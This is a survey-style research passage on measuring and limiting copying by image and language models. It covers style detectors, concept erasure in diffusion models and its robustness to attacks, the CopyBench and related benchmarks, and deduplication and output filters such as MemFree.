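Somepalli and colleagues tested CSD on 80,096 works by 1,119 artists from the online collection WikiArt. CSD's nearest match was by the right artist 64.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for CLIP, a general network trained to match images with captions, and 0.09 per cent for guessing. SSCD scored 36.0 per cent, so even a copy detector retains considerable information about the artist. CSD often confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted many landscapes, and Picasso with his fellow Cubist Georges Braque. In a separate test with four options per question, 30 people without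 art training did worse than every network except SSCD.

### Artists' styles in Stable Diffusion

Somepalli and colleagues then used CSD to examine Stable Diffusion 2.1. They averaged the descriptors of each of 96 artists' works, asked the generator for a painting in each artist's style, and compared the results with the averages. Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov scored high. The fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low, although the earlier Stable Diffusion 1.4 had imitated him well. The researchers learned only after finishing the study that version 2.1's training data had reportedly excluded his work.

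This is good evidence that CSD detects something real, but the test elicits a style only by naming the artist. A low score could also mean that the generator has learned the style but no longer links it to the name. Somepalli and colleagues suspect that the developers removed several other artists too, but the scores alone can't establish this.

The study also tested prompts that specified a subject. Artists who scored high without a specified subject generally scored high with one, which suggests that CSD responds more to style than to content. But when Somepalli and colleagues searched their collection for the closest match to each generated image, the match was by the right artist 24.5 per cent of the time for simple prompts, 10.8 per cent for pictures of women, and 4.9 per cent for pictures of dogs. Either the generator applies styles poorly to unfamiliar subjects, or CSD partly relies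 on the artist's usual subjects. The first explanation has some support, because styles carried over to dogs better for artists who had painted varied work. Picasso's style, for example, carried over better than that of Antoine Blanchard, who is known for Paris street scenes.

Other work also shows that asking for a painter's style can bring in the painter's subjects. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, mapped which parts of an image each word of the prompt influenced in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model. Over 16,000 prompts, the word for the object and the word for the style usually affected different regions. Rembrandt was the only artist for whom these regions overlapped more than those of other word pairs, and a cow in his style was shown wearing clothes. An image of a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, also included a woman.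 The maps are limited evidence that the model separates style from content, because a style word that affects only the background hasn't changed how the object is painted. Song, Liu and Shou (2024), in *DiffSim*, found more direct signs of separation in an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, where shallower layers were better for comparing styles and deeper layers for comparing subjects.

### StyleDecoupler: subtracting the content

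CSD needs a large labelled collection, and it inherits that collection's gaps. *StyleDecoupler* (Jia, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) instead starts from existing networks. CLIP's description of an image includes both style and content, because the captions it was trained on mention both. DINOv2, trained without captions on heavily edited images, captures little of the style. StyleDecoupler therefore uses DINOv2 to identify the content in CLIP's description and subtracts it.

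Jia and colleagues first retrain DINOv2 so that its numbers line up with CLIP's. For each picture, they add CLIP's image description to its encoding of a style description written by GPT-4o, which gives a vector *s*. They combine DINOv2's output with a written content description in the same way to get *c*. After scaling both vectors to length 1, they compute

s′ = s − α(s·c)c, where α = max(0, 1 − s·c),

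and rescale the result. The product (s·c)c is the part of *s* that points in the direction of *c*. With α = 1, the formula would remove all of it.

But α shrinks as the two vectors become more alike, so the method removes least when style and content overlap most. A starting cosine of 0.2 between the vectors falls to 0.04, while 0.6 falls to 0.41 and 0.9 only to 0.88. Jia and colleagues do this on purpose, to preserve connections between style and subject that belong to the style, but it makes their name for the result, "pure style", too strong.

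The StyleDecoupler paper tested retrieval on WikiArt and on WeART, its own collection of 280,000 works with more Chinese painting and children's illustration. On WikiArt, StyleDecoupler's nearest match was right 63.6 per cent of the time and CSD's 63.1 per cent. The difference was much larger on WeART's Chinese art, where StyleDecoupler scored 63.9 per cent and CSD 37.8 per cent. Unmodified CLIP scored 52.5 per cent there, so the specialised training that turned CLIP into CSD had made it less accurate on Chinese art.

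Most of StyleDecoupler's gain over CLIP on WikiArt came from GPT-4o's descriptions, which raised accuracy from 58.4 to 62.1 per cent. Subtracting content added the remaining 1.5 points. As with text style embeddings, retrieval is an imperfect test of whether content has been removed, because a painter's favourite subjects help to identify the painter.

### How concept erasure works

Some developers want a generator to stop imitating an artist, but retraining it without the artist's work is expensive. Concept erasure changes the existing model instead. Most research on it concerns diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image, given the prompt, and the generator removes some of that noise.

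Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give the usual objective for one large family of methods. Leaving out the averages over images, noise and prompts, it is

L = ‖ε′(z, e) − ε(z, a)‖² + ‖ε′(z, p) − ε(z, p)‖².

Here *z* is a noisy image, ε is the original network's estimate of the noise, and ε′ is the estimate of the network being changed. The prompt *e* names the style to erase, *a* is a neutral prompt called the anchor, and *p* is a prompt on which behaviour should stay the same. If *e* is "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" and *a* is "a painting", the first term trains the new network to respond to *e* as the original network responded to *a*. The second term penalises changes in its response to *p*.

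Other methods edit the weights that connect words to regions of the picture, sometimes with a formula instead of further training. The choice of anchor matters in either case. According to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the best anchor is close in meaning to the erased concept but not associated with it, and anchors chosen by hand or at random often damage other concepts.

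Pham and colleagues argue that a single keyword is too narrow to define a concept, because prompts can refer to it in many ways. They put both the erased concept and its anchor into the same varied contexts, such as "waving" for a person, so that the two prompts differ only in the concept. In a test on erasing garbage trucks, adding these contexts to a standard method called ESD raised recognition of other objects from 65 to 78 per cent and removed slightly more of the trucks.

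### Measuring removal and damage

Tests of style removal must also measure what a model can still generate, because a model that produced only grey rectangles would have lost Van Gogh's style completely. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built the *UnlearnCanvas* benchmark for this. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial editing service to render every photograph in 60 styles. This gives the same content in many styles and the same style on many contents, which is the kind of matched data that the theorems on separating style from content require.

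Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures, erased one concept at a time, and had classifiers label the new outputs. For a style, the three main measures are:

- *Unlearning accuracy*: the share of images requested in the erased style that the classifier does not assign to that style.
- *In-domain retain accuracy*: the share of images requested in other styles that it labels correctly.
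- *Cross-domain retain accuracy*: the share of images whose object it labels correctly.

Higher is better on all three scores. But some papers use "unlearning accuracy" for the share of images in which the classifier still recognises the erased style, so lower is better. If the style remains in 10 of 100 images, the first convention gives 90 per cent and the second gives 10. A reader who compares two papers without checking which convention each uses can easily mistake the worse method for the better one.

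On the benchmark, methods that removed a style equally well differed in how much else they damaged. ESD and another method, UCE, both removed the target style from about 98 per cent of images. After ESD, the classifiers still recognised 81 per cent of other styles and 94 per cent of objects. After UCE, the figures were 60 and 48 per cent. A third method, CA, kept 96 per cent of other styles but removed the target style from only 61 per cent of images. For six of the nine methods, erasing a style damaged objects more than it damaged other styles. The damage can also be specific. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that after a method called SDD erased the "Cartoon" style, the model had trouble with sketches, watercolours and butterflies.

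These editing-filter styles are easier to recognise than real painters' styles. A filter applies the same look every time, whereas a painter's work varies over a career. Zhang and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 98 per cent of images generated in their filter styles, while a similar classifier for WikiArt correctly labelled only about 57 per cent of generated images.

### Results from 2026

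Several methods do very well on UnlearnCanvas. Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, tested ESD and three newer methods on ten of its styles and found that they removed the target style from 95 to 100 per cent of images. The best of the four, ACE, removed it from every image and kept 98 per cent of other styles and 95 per cent of objects.

Styles from art history gave a different result. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) erased ten of them from SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that produces an image in one step. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the requested style in 87.1 per cent of images. Afterwards, it recognised the erased style in 6.4 to 31.8 per cent, depending on the method, and other styles in 55.2 to 82.4 per cent. The table includes five standard methods and two versions retrained on difficult starting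 noise. Lower is better in every column except "Other styles".

| Method | Erased style, mean (%) | Other styles, mean (%) | Impressionism (%) | Monet (%) | Van Gogh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 87.1 | 87.1 | 95 | 100 | 87 |
| AGE | 31.8 | 65.4 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| EAP | 31.8 | 68.1 | 97 | 100 | 0 |
| ESD | 26.1 | 58.7 | 98 | 88 | 0 |
| ACE | 31.1 | 81.9 | 100 | 53 | 0 |
| RECELER | 19.2 | 58.6 | 85 | 79 | 3 |
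| ACE, noise-trained | 20.4 | 82.4 | 62 | 14 | 0 |
| RECELER, noise-trained | 6.4 | 55.2 | 0 | 23 | 6 |

The averages hide large differences between styles. Every method almost eliminated Van Gogh's style, but the five standard methods barely reduced Impressionism. The classifier may already see this model's generic paintings as Impressionist. If so, replacing "Impressionism" with a neutral prompt would change little. The measures of erasure and retention also conflict for Impressionism, because erasing it thoroughly should damage Monet's style, which the test counts as a failure to retain another style.

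This makes Van Gogh a poor choice as the only test of style erasure. A method that erases his style may still fail on styles that are less distinctive or that overlap with others. He is nevertheless a very common choice. *HOSE* (2026) uses him and reports washed-out colours and distorted shapes from earlier methods. *Obliviate* (2026) also uses him, and extends erasure to generators that build an image token by token, as a language model builds a sentence.

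### How often erased styles return

Ordinary prompts are a weak test of whether a style has been removed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial prompts brought removal below 60 per cent for all nine methods on their benchmark. Researchers have since added such prompts to the erasure training, which alternates between finding an input that still produces the concept and changing the model so that this input no longer does.

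Yin and colleagues compared several of these defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 prompts for Van Gogh and three kinds of attack. The table shows how often a classifier recognised his style. It also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompts (%) | Under three attacks (%) | FID |
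|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80 | 88–100 | 14.05 |
| ESD (no adversarial training) | 4 | 12–36 | 14.55 |
| RECE | 14 | 20–64 | 13.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 0–4 | 14.06 |
| Receler | 0 | 0 | 15.07 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 | 16.19 |
| S-GRACE | 0 | 0 | 13.87 |

Robustness involved a visible trade-off for Receler and STEREO, but almost none for AdvUnlearn or S-GRACE, Yin and colleagues' own method. Attacks recovered Picasso's style in at most 2 per cent of attempts after S-GRACE, compared with 8 to 24 per cent after ESD. But even zero recoveries in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent, and Yin and colleagues say that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to a fourth attack.

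How much erasing a concept damages a model's other outputs depends heavily on the loss term that preserves them. When Yin and colleagues removed that term while erasing nudity, no attack they tried succeeded, but the model could no longer produce coherent images of anything, so its FID rose from 15 to 87.

An erased concept can also return without any attack. A diffusion model starts each image from different random noise, and some starting points can still lead to the erased concept, as Koma and colleagues found in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*. They took prompts that had not produced the concept from one fixed starting point and tried 20 others. With four standard erasure methods, the concept reappeared in 4 to 25 per cent of images. Focusing training on the starting points that still produced it reduced this to between 0.5 and 10 per cent, with image quality slightly better in some cases and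 slightly worse in others. These rates are for nudity, and styles may behave differently, but they show that one image per prompt is weak evidence that any concept has been erased.

### What style erasure leaves behind

Style erasure is the wrong tool for a developer who wants imitation without copying, because it stops the model from painting new scenes in an artist's manner, which copyright law mostly allows, and may leave it able to reproduce the artist's existing pictures. Zhang and colleagues note that erasure usually targets abstract concepts because the specific training images behind them are hard to locate. None of the benchmark's seven measures tests for copies of training images. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares outputs with the erased artist's real works, but it uses the distance between them to show that the style is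 gone, and a large average distance could still hide a few exact copies.

The erasure objective may even protect memorised pictures. Its second term rewards the new network for matching the old one on every preserved prompt. If one of those prompts produced a near-copy of a training photograph, as the name "Ann Graham Lotz" did in Stable Diffusion, the term rewards the model for continuing to produce it. Erasing Van Gogh's name would probably block copies that the model produces only in response to that name, but a prompt that gives a painting's title without the artist might still produce one.

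A developer could instead try to erase a particular picture while preserving the style. The closest test in UnlearnCanvas erases one combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, and checks whether the model can still produce cats in that style and dogs in others. ESD removed the combination from 91 per cent of images, but the style survived on other objects only 5 per cent of the time, and the object survived in other styles only 15 per cent of the time. SalUn, which changes only the most relevant weights, kept the style 62 per cent of the time and the object 71 per cent of the time, but removed the combination only 42 per cent of the time. None of the nine methods both removed the combination reliably and kept the style. A single painting is also a narrower target than every possible picture of a dog in Van Gogh's style.

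Researchers could test this directly with the two detectors. They could collect prompts that make a generator reproduce training pictures, run them many times before and after an erasure, and score the outputs with both SSCD and CSD. If the erasure removed the copies but not the style, the SSCD score would fall and the CSD score would stay high.

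## CopyBench: scoring copied characters and plot as well as copied words

The paraphrase about the widow and her nine clocks kept all the content of the original sentence but scored only 0.19 on ROUGE-L. A whole novel rewritten this way would keep the same characters and plot but pass any test based on shared words. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a 1930 case that American courts still follow, the court held that copyright protection cannot be limited to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

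*COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) cites that decision and presents a test with two parts. The first measures how often a language model continues a novel in the novel's own words. The second measures how often a model reuses a novel's events and characters when prompted for an original story.

### Continuing a passage from a novel

For the half of CopyBench that tests literal copying, Chen and colleagues took 758 passages from 16 copyrighted novels, all probably in ChatGPT's training data. The model receives 200 words from a novel and has to continue the text. ROUGE-L compares its continuation with the novel's next 50 words, and a score above 0.8 counts as copying. Each passage is used with three versions of the instructions, for a total of 2,274 prompts.

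The threshold is strict. In one example, Llama 2 70B continued a passage from the first Harry Potter book with 25 words that matched the original exactly, followed by new dialogue. The continuation scored 0.61, which was too low to count as copying.

### Checking a new story for old events and characters

The second half uses plot summaries of 118 novels from the CliffsNotes study guides. GPT-4 extracts about 20 main events and a list of characters with their aliases from each summary. Each of the first five events then serves as the opening of a story, which the model continues for about 500 words. All three versions of the instructions call for an original story, and two also specify that it should be distinct from existing copyrighted novels. There are 1,770 prompts.

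A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, checks whether any 128-token segment of a story supports the claim that a given event happened. A program detects characters by searching for exact matches to any of their names. A story counts as event copying if more than five events recur in it, and as character copying if more than three characters do. Names in the opening don't count, because a model can repeat them from its prompt without having memorised anything.

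This reasonable exclusion can hide obvious copying. In one of the benchmark's openings, Atticus Finch, Scout's father, defends Tom Robinson. A Llama 2 model continued the story with the trial, the guilty verdict and Tom's death while trying to escape from prison, which is the plot of Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The software did not flag the story for copying either events or characters. It found four copied events, which was too few, and no copied characters, because the opening had already named Atticus, Scout and Tom.

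Exact name matching can also produce false alarms. The list for *To Kill a Mockingbird* includes Tom, Jack, Bob and Alexandra, so an unrelated story about four people with those names would count as character copying. A model that renamed Lee's characters would avoid every character match, and might avoid many event matches too, since the event descriptions contain names.

*Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), a study of language models in Urdu, handles renamed characters by leaving names out of the comparison. A judge model reduces the original story to four to eight plot points, such as a thirsty animal finding water it cannot reach, and estimates what fraction recur in the same causal order. It compares characters by their role in the story. A story counts as memorised if it passes the threshold on at least two of plot, theme and ending. A fable with a new plot can therefore count if it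 has the same moral and a similar ending, although anyone may use a moral. One researcher set the thresholds by hand. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), whose judge model follows EU copyright doctrine, compares characters' traits, relationships and development.

Chen and colleagues had human annotators check the software's decisions on 82 stories. The annotators confirmed 93 per cent of the character matches but only 68 per cent of the event matches. The sample deliberately over-represented stories with many matches, so the share of wrong matches is probably higher in ordinary stories, where real matches are rarer.

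### Copying rates in the models of 2024

The table shows the share of prompts that led to each kind of copying. These models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the rates.

| Model | Literal (%) | Events (%) | Characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
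| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Within each Llama family, the largest model copied far more than the smallest. The small models almost never reproduced 50 words of a novel, but they sometimes reused its characters. The prompts began with a famous novel's own plot, and copying would presumably be much less frequent with ordinary requests.

Models that copied more were generally better at answering factual questions about the books. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception, with the best factual recall of all the models but a literal copying rate of only 0.4 per cent, so a model can retain a book's facts without often reciting its text. However, OpenAI may have added protections against copying, so the low rate may not come from the model itself.

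Reducing literal copying often left the other kinds almost unchanged. When Chen and colleagues blocked Llama 3 70B from repeating runs of words from the novels, literal copying fell from 10.5 to 0.6 per cent, but character copying only fell from 15.6 to 15.5 per cent. Telling the model not to copy had little effect on either. In one version of Llama 2 13B, event copying rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent after instruction tuning and preference optimisation. That is a rise from about 5 stories to 27, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

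Later papers have reused parts of the benchmark. *ISACL* (2025) takes prompts from both halves. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses the 16 novels for its main test of copying, with six measures of shared wording, and covers non-literal copying in an appendix.

### Existing text in ordinary use

CopyBench steers models towards particular novels. Aerni, Rando and colleagues instead used 3,696 everyday requests, such as a travel blog post, a tutorial or a film review, in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). They searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters with the models' outputs. The overlap rate is the share of an output that falls inside these matches.

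Average overlap rates ranged from about 7 per cent for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to over 15 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Real conversations from two public collections gave similar figures. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27 per cent. For story prompts from Reddit, half the outputs had no overlap.

Fifty characters is about nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases that two people could easily write independently. Aerni and colleagues therefore compared the models' output with stories, explanations and film reviews that people had written after the models' training ended. The median human overlap was zero for all three kinds of text, but the average for film reviews was over 7 per cent because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 human reviews with at least 80 per cent overlap, 101 contained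 verbatim copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from elsewhere.

The models' longest matches are stronger evidence of memorisation. About 2.5 per cent of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. A system prompt discouraging copying reduced the average overlap of Llama 3.1 models from about 16 to 6 per cent. Even with such a prompt, models occasionally reproduced 600 to 700 characters in a row.

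An automatic check in *StoryScope* (2026) compared 50,672 machine-written stories with human stories and flagged 352 (0.70 per cent) as high risk. For GPT-5.4, near-verbatim overlap occurred in 0.07 per cent of comparisons. The strongest cases mostly involved frequently reprinted classics such as *Heart of Darkness* and *The Legend of Sleepy Hollow*, which are in the public domain in the United States.

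### Six models imitating 100 reviewers

None of these studies measured whether the outputs were in the right style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) measured both style and copying in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* They chose 100 Amazon reviewers who wrote very consistently, and gave each of six models three reviews by one reviewer at a time. They asked the model to write a new review of 600 to 900 words in that person's style, about a kind of product the examples did not cover. They used a simple prompt and a second one that described what to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and told the model not to copy specific sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

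To measure style, Gupta and Ishihara compared six embeddings on pairs of human reviews. The best, LUAR, scored 0.96 at telling same-author pairs from different-author pairs, where 0.5 is chance. The embedding from Wegmann and colleagues scored lowest, at 0.88. A machine-written review passed if its LUAR distance from the examples was below the value that best separated the two kinds of human pairs.

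Gupta and Ishihara then looked for reused sentences. They checked for exact matches and also calculated a Jaccard score, which is the number of three-word runs two sentences share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. One reviewer had written that convincing Fitbit to implement something "is the hard part". A model changed "fitbit" to "the developers" and kept the rest, so the two sentences share five of ten distinct runs and score 0.5. As a human baseline, Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each reviewer's reviews with three others by the same reviewer. The table shows the results for the prompt that forbade copying. The last column gives the average of each reviewer's highest Jaccard score.

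| Writer | Passed as the reviewer (%) | Exact sentence matches | Mean highest Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers themselves | – | 58 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 690 | 0.902 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 17 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 47 | 0.280 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0 | 3 | 0.159 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 2 | 0.089 |

Gemini 3 Pro imitated style best by far, but it also repeated about three and a half sentences per review from its examples, while the human reviewers repeated about one sentence in every five reviews. Telling Gemini not to copy made little difference; it had 743 exact matches with the simple prompt. The same instruction worked much better on Grok 4.1 Fast, whose matches fell from 38 to 2.

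These results show that a style embedding can reward copying, but they are not evidence of what Gemini's weights store, because Gemini was copying from its prompt. Some matches are hard to classify. "And THAT is all that matters to me" could be a reviewer's favourite phrase, which a good imitator might be right to use. Most of the other models had less overlap than the human baseline, which may mean they obeyed the instruction or missed the reviewers' habitual phrases. Their low style scores make the second explanation more likely.

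The models were current in January 2026, and newer ones may do better. The reviewers were also unusually easy to imitate because they wrote consistently, and nearly all the models imitated consistent writers more closely.

### What an adequate test needs

Gupta and Ishihara conclude that researchers should never rely on a style score without also checking for overlap. Researchers also need to combine the two scores for each output, because separate averages can mislead. Suppose a user wants original stories in a novelist's style. Half of one model's stories are copied from the novelist, and the other half are original but sound nothing like the novelist. Half of a second model's stories are original and in the right style, and the other half are copied from somebody else's novel. Both models score 50 per cent for style and 50 per cent for originality, but only the second ever produces what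 the user wants.

The test should include subjects the author never wrote about, such as the inland bank for the sea novelist. Copying is less likely on these subjects because no existing page fits the request, so the test also needs requests close to the author's books.

Writers reuse common phrases and repeat themselves, so zero overlap is the wrong target and a human baseline is necessary. For a novelist, a natural baseline is the overlap between their own books.

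Tests also need many samples from each prompt, and should report the worst result as well as the average. If a prompt produces a copied page in 1 per cent of attempts, a test with one sample will miss it 99 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for 100 samples and 5 per cent for 300. CopyBench takes one continuation per prompt, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, so it cannot detect such occasional copying. Wang and colleagues report both the average and the maximum length of the word sequences that outputs share with an author's training passages. Book coverage scores add up how much of one book many outputs together reproduce.

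Finally, someone other than the developer should choose the prompts. A developer who repeatedly tests a method on CopyBench's 16 novels may unintentionally tune it to them. Using real conversations, as Aerni and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but testing deliberate extraction also requires adversarial prompts from outsiders.

### When copies are rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the outputs it flags if copies are rare. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 are copies, and a detector finds every copy. If its specificity is 99 per cent, it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 non-copies, or 9,999 outputs. Only about one in 101 of the 10,099 outputs it flags is a copy.

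This detector would be nearly useless for comparing methods. If a new training method eliminated copying, the number of flagged outputs would fall only from 10,099 to 10,000. A developer who counted every flag as copying would conclude that the method had reduced copying by 1 per cent.

Specificity would have to be about 99.99 per cent for half of the flagged outputs to be copies. A second check on the flagged outputs, also with 99 per cent specificity, would achieve this if its errors were independent of the first check's. But two detectors that count shared words will tend to make the same mistakes, for example on stock phrases and famous quotations. A human reader or a search for the source passage is a better second check.

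The problem is less severe when copying is more common. *StoryScope* found a near-verbatim overlap rate of 0.07 per cent for GPT-5.4. If that share of outputs were copies, about 7 per cent of the flags would be correct.

### Scores and court decisions

A more basic objection is that nobody has validated any of these scores against court decisions. No court chose five events or three characters as the threshold for infringement, and Chen and colleagues warn against drawing legal conclusions from their CopyBench results. Validation would be difficult now because there are few decisions to compare with. Haviv and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no court had yet ruled decisively on whether a model's outputs infringe, largely because plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of infringing outputs.

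Before comparing two works, American courts filter out unprotected material, including facts, ideas and the standard elements of a genre. CopyBench does no such filtering and gives every event equal weight, so the start of a trial, which occurs in any courtroom drama, counts as much as Boo Radley rescuing the children in *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

Haviv and colleagues treat benchmark results as signals of where to reduce risk, not as findings of infringement. This use is sensible, and it only requires that outputs with higher scores be riskier on the whole for a developer. That seems likely, since a story that reuses ten of a novel's events should usually be at least as risky as one that reuses two.

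Models and methods are harder to rank when one does better on some measures and worse on others. Llama 3 70B copied more than Llama 3 8B on all three measures, so it was clearly the riskier model on this test. GPT-4 Turbo copied less wording than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters. Deciding which of those two carries more legal risk requires a judgement, not included in the benchmark, about how much each kind of copying matters.

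## Filters that block near-duplicates of known text

CopyBench measures copying after a model has finished writing. Before the user sees the output, a developer can also compare it with a stored library of protected text and block or change whatever matches. The model doesn't have to learn the difference between imitation and reproduction, because the filter looks for matches instead. Filtering requires no retraining and works on any model whose outputs pass through the developer's software, but deciding what counts as a match is difficult.

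### Exact matches and Bloom filters

The simplest filter stores every run of *n* words in the library and checks whether any run of *n* words in the output is among them. A large library contains billions of runs, so engineers often store them in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the software passes it through several hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a run from the output, the software computes its positions the same way and reads the bits there. If any of them is 0, the run is not in the library, so the filter never misses a stored run. If all of them are 1, the run is probably in the library, but other runs may have set those bits, so the filter sometimes gives a false positive.

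For N stored runs and a false positive rate *p*, the filter needs

m = −N ln p / (ln 2)²

bits and (m/N) ln 2 hash functions. A rate of 1 per cent requires about 9.6 bits per run and seven hash functions, however long the runs are. The saving has a cost: the filter contains no text, so a match doesn't reveal which book it came from.

### Partial matches and MinHash

Changing one word in every run defeats an exact lookup. Jaccard similarity, which Gupta and Ishihara used to find reused sentences, tolerates small edits better. The sentence about the widow's nine clocks has 13 three-word runs, and its near-copy, which replaces "not one" with "none", has 12. They share 9, so there are 13 + 12 − 9 = 16 distinct runs, and the similarity is 9/16, or 0.56.

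Calculating this for every pair of documents in a large collection would take too long, so engineers estimate it with MinHash. In effect, MinHash shuffles the 16 runs into a random order and notes which of each sentence's runs comes first. The two sentences have the same first run if the order begins with a run they share, such as "agreed with the", but not if it begins with a run found in only one of them, such as "clocks and none" in the near-copy. Since 9 of the 16 runs are shared, the probability of a match is 9/16. Over 100 random orders, the first runs should match about 56 times, give or take 5.

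In practice, a hash function produces each order by giving every run a scrambled number, and the run with the smallest number comes first. The list of smallest numbers, one from each order, is the document's signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard similarity, so the software doesn't have to compare the documents themselves.

### Removing duplicates before training

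Developers also use the same lookups before training, to remove repeated text from the data. Models are much more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in the data, and web data is very repetitive. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence of wedding advice 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

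They tried two methods. The first sorted every position in the collection alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts repeated passages next to each other, and removed repeats of at least 50 tokens. The second used MinHash signatures of 9,000 numbers, in 450 groups of 20. Two documents became a candidate pair if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group, which for similarity *s* has probability

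1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The chance that two documents are grouped as near-duplicates is under 1 per cent at a similarity of 0.56, about 30 per cent at 0.7 and over 99 per cent at 0.8, so the grouping has a fairly sharp threshold. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often than models trained on the original data, and predicted new text just as well.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages repeated up to about 100 times, but not of passages repeated more often. One likely reason is that heavily repeated passages exist in many slightly different versions, which the software doesn't recognise as duplicates.

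In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted artificial 100-token passages in the training data of four small models, along with altered copies, and compared the effect of altered and exact copies on memorisation. A copy with 10 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases counted for 0.13 to 0.34, with higher values for those that kept more of the original wording.

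Near-duplicates are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues looked at passages with about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a dataset whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They estimated that each passage had about 4,000 more copies that differed from it by at most 14 edits. Removing every copy that shared a 50-token run with the passage would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits of it.

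In these small models, memorisation depended much more on shared words than on shared meaning, but that may change with scale. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. If so, removing repeated wording will do less to prevent memorisation in larger models.

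In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. A model trained with a stricter filter, which also deleted partial matches, completed about 1 per cent. Some of the passages that the new models still completed had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data. Others were predictable, such as counting sequences, which a model can complete without having memorised them.

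### MemFree: blocking a word at a time

Deduplication leaves some memorised text in the model, so developers also filter its output. The best-known method is MemFree decoding, which Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Each time the model generates a candidate token, the software checks whether that token would complete a ten-token run in a Bloom filter. If it would, the software sets its probability to zero and the model selects another.

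Ippolito and colleagues built their filter from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection, but included only runs of text that occurred at least ten times. This reduced the filter from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes. A GPT-Neo model with six billion parameters reproduced more than 12,000 training passages word for word without the filter, and four with it. Those four occurred too rarely for the filter to include them.

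The filter prevented nearly all memorised output, as usually defined. But the model often stayed close to the original by changing a token whenever the filter blocked it, for example by misspelling a word or writing "&" for "and". Suppose a filter blocks any five-word run from the clock sentence. The model can write "The widow Harl kept", but "nine" would complete a five-word run, so the model writes "9". It can then write "clocks, and not one", but it has to replace "of" and, later, "tide". The result might be "The widow Harl kept 9 clocks, and not one among them agreed with the tides." No five-word run matches the source, but 12 of the 15 words are the same.

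MemFree reduced similarity to the original on average, because a forced change often led the model away from the passage. It failed when the model returned to the passage.

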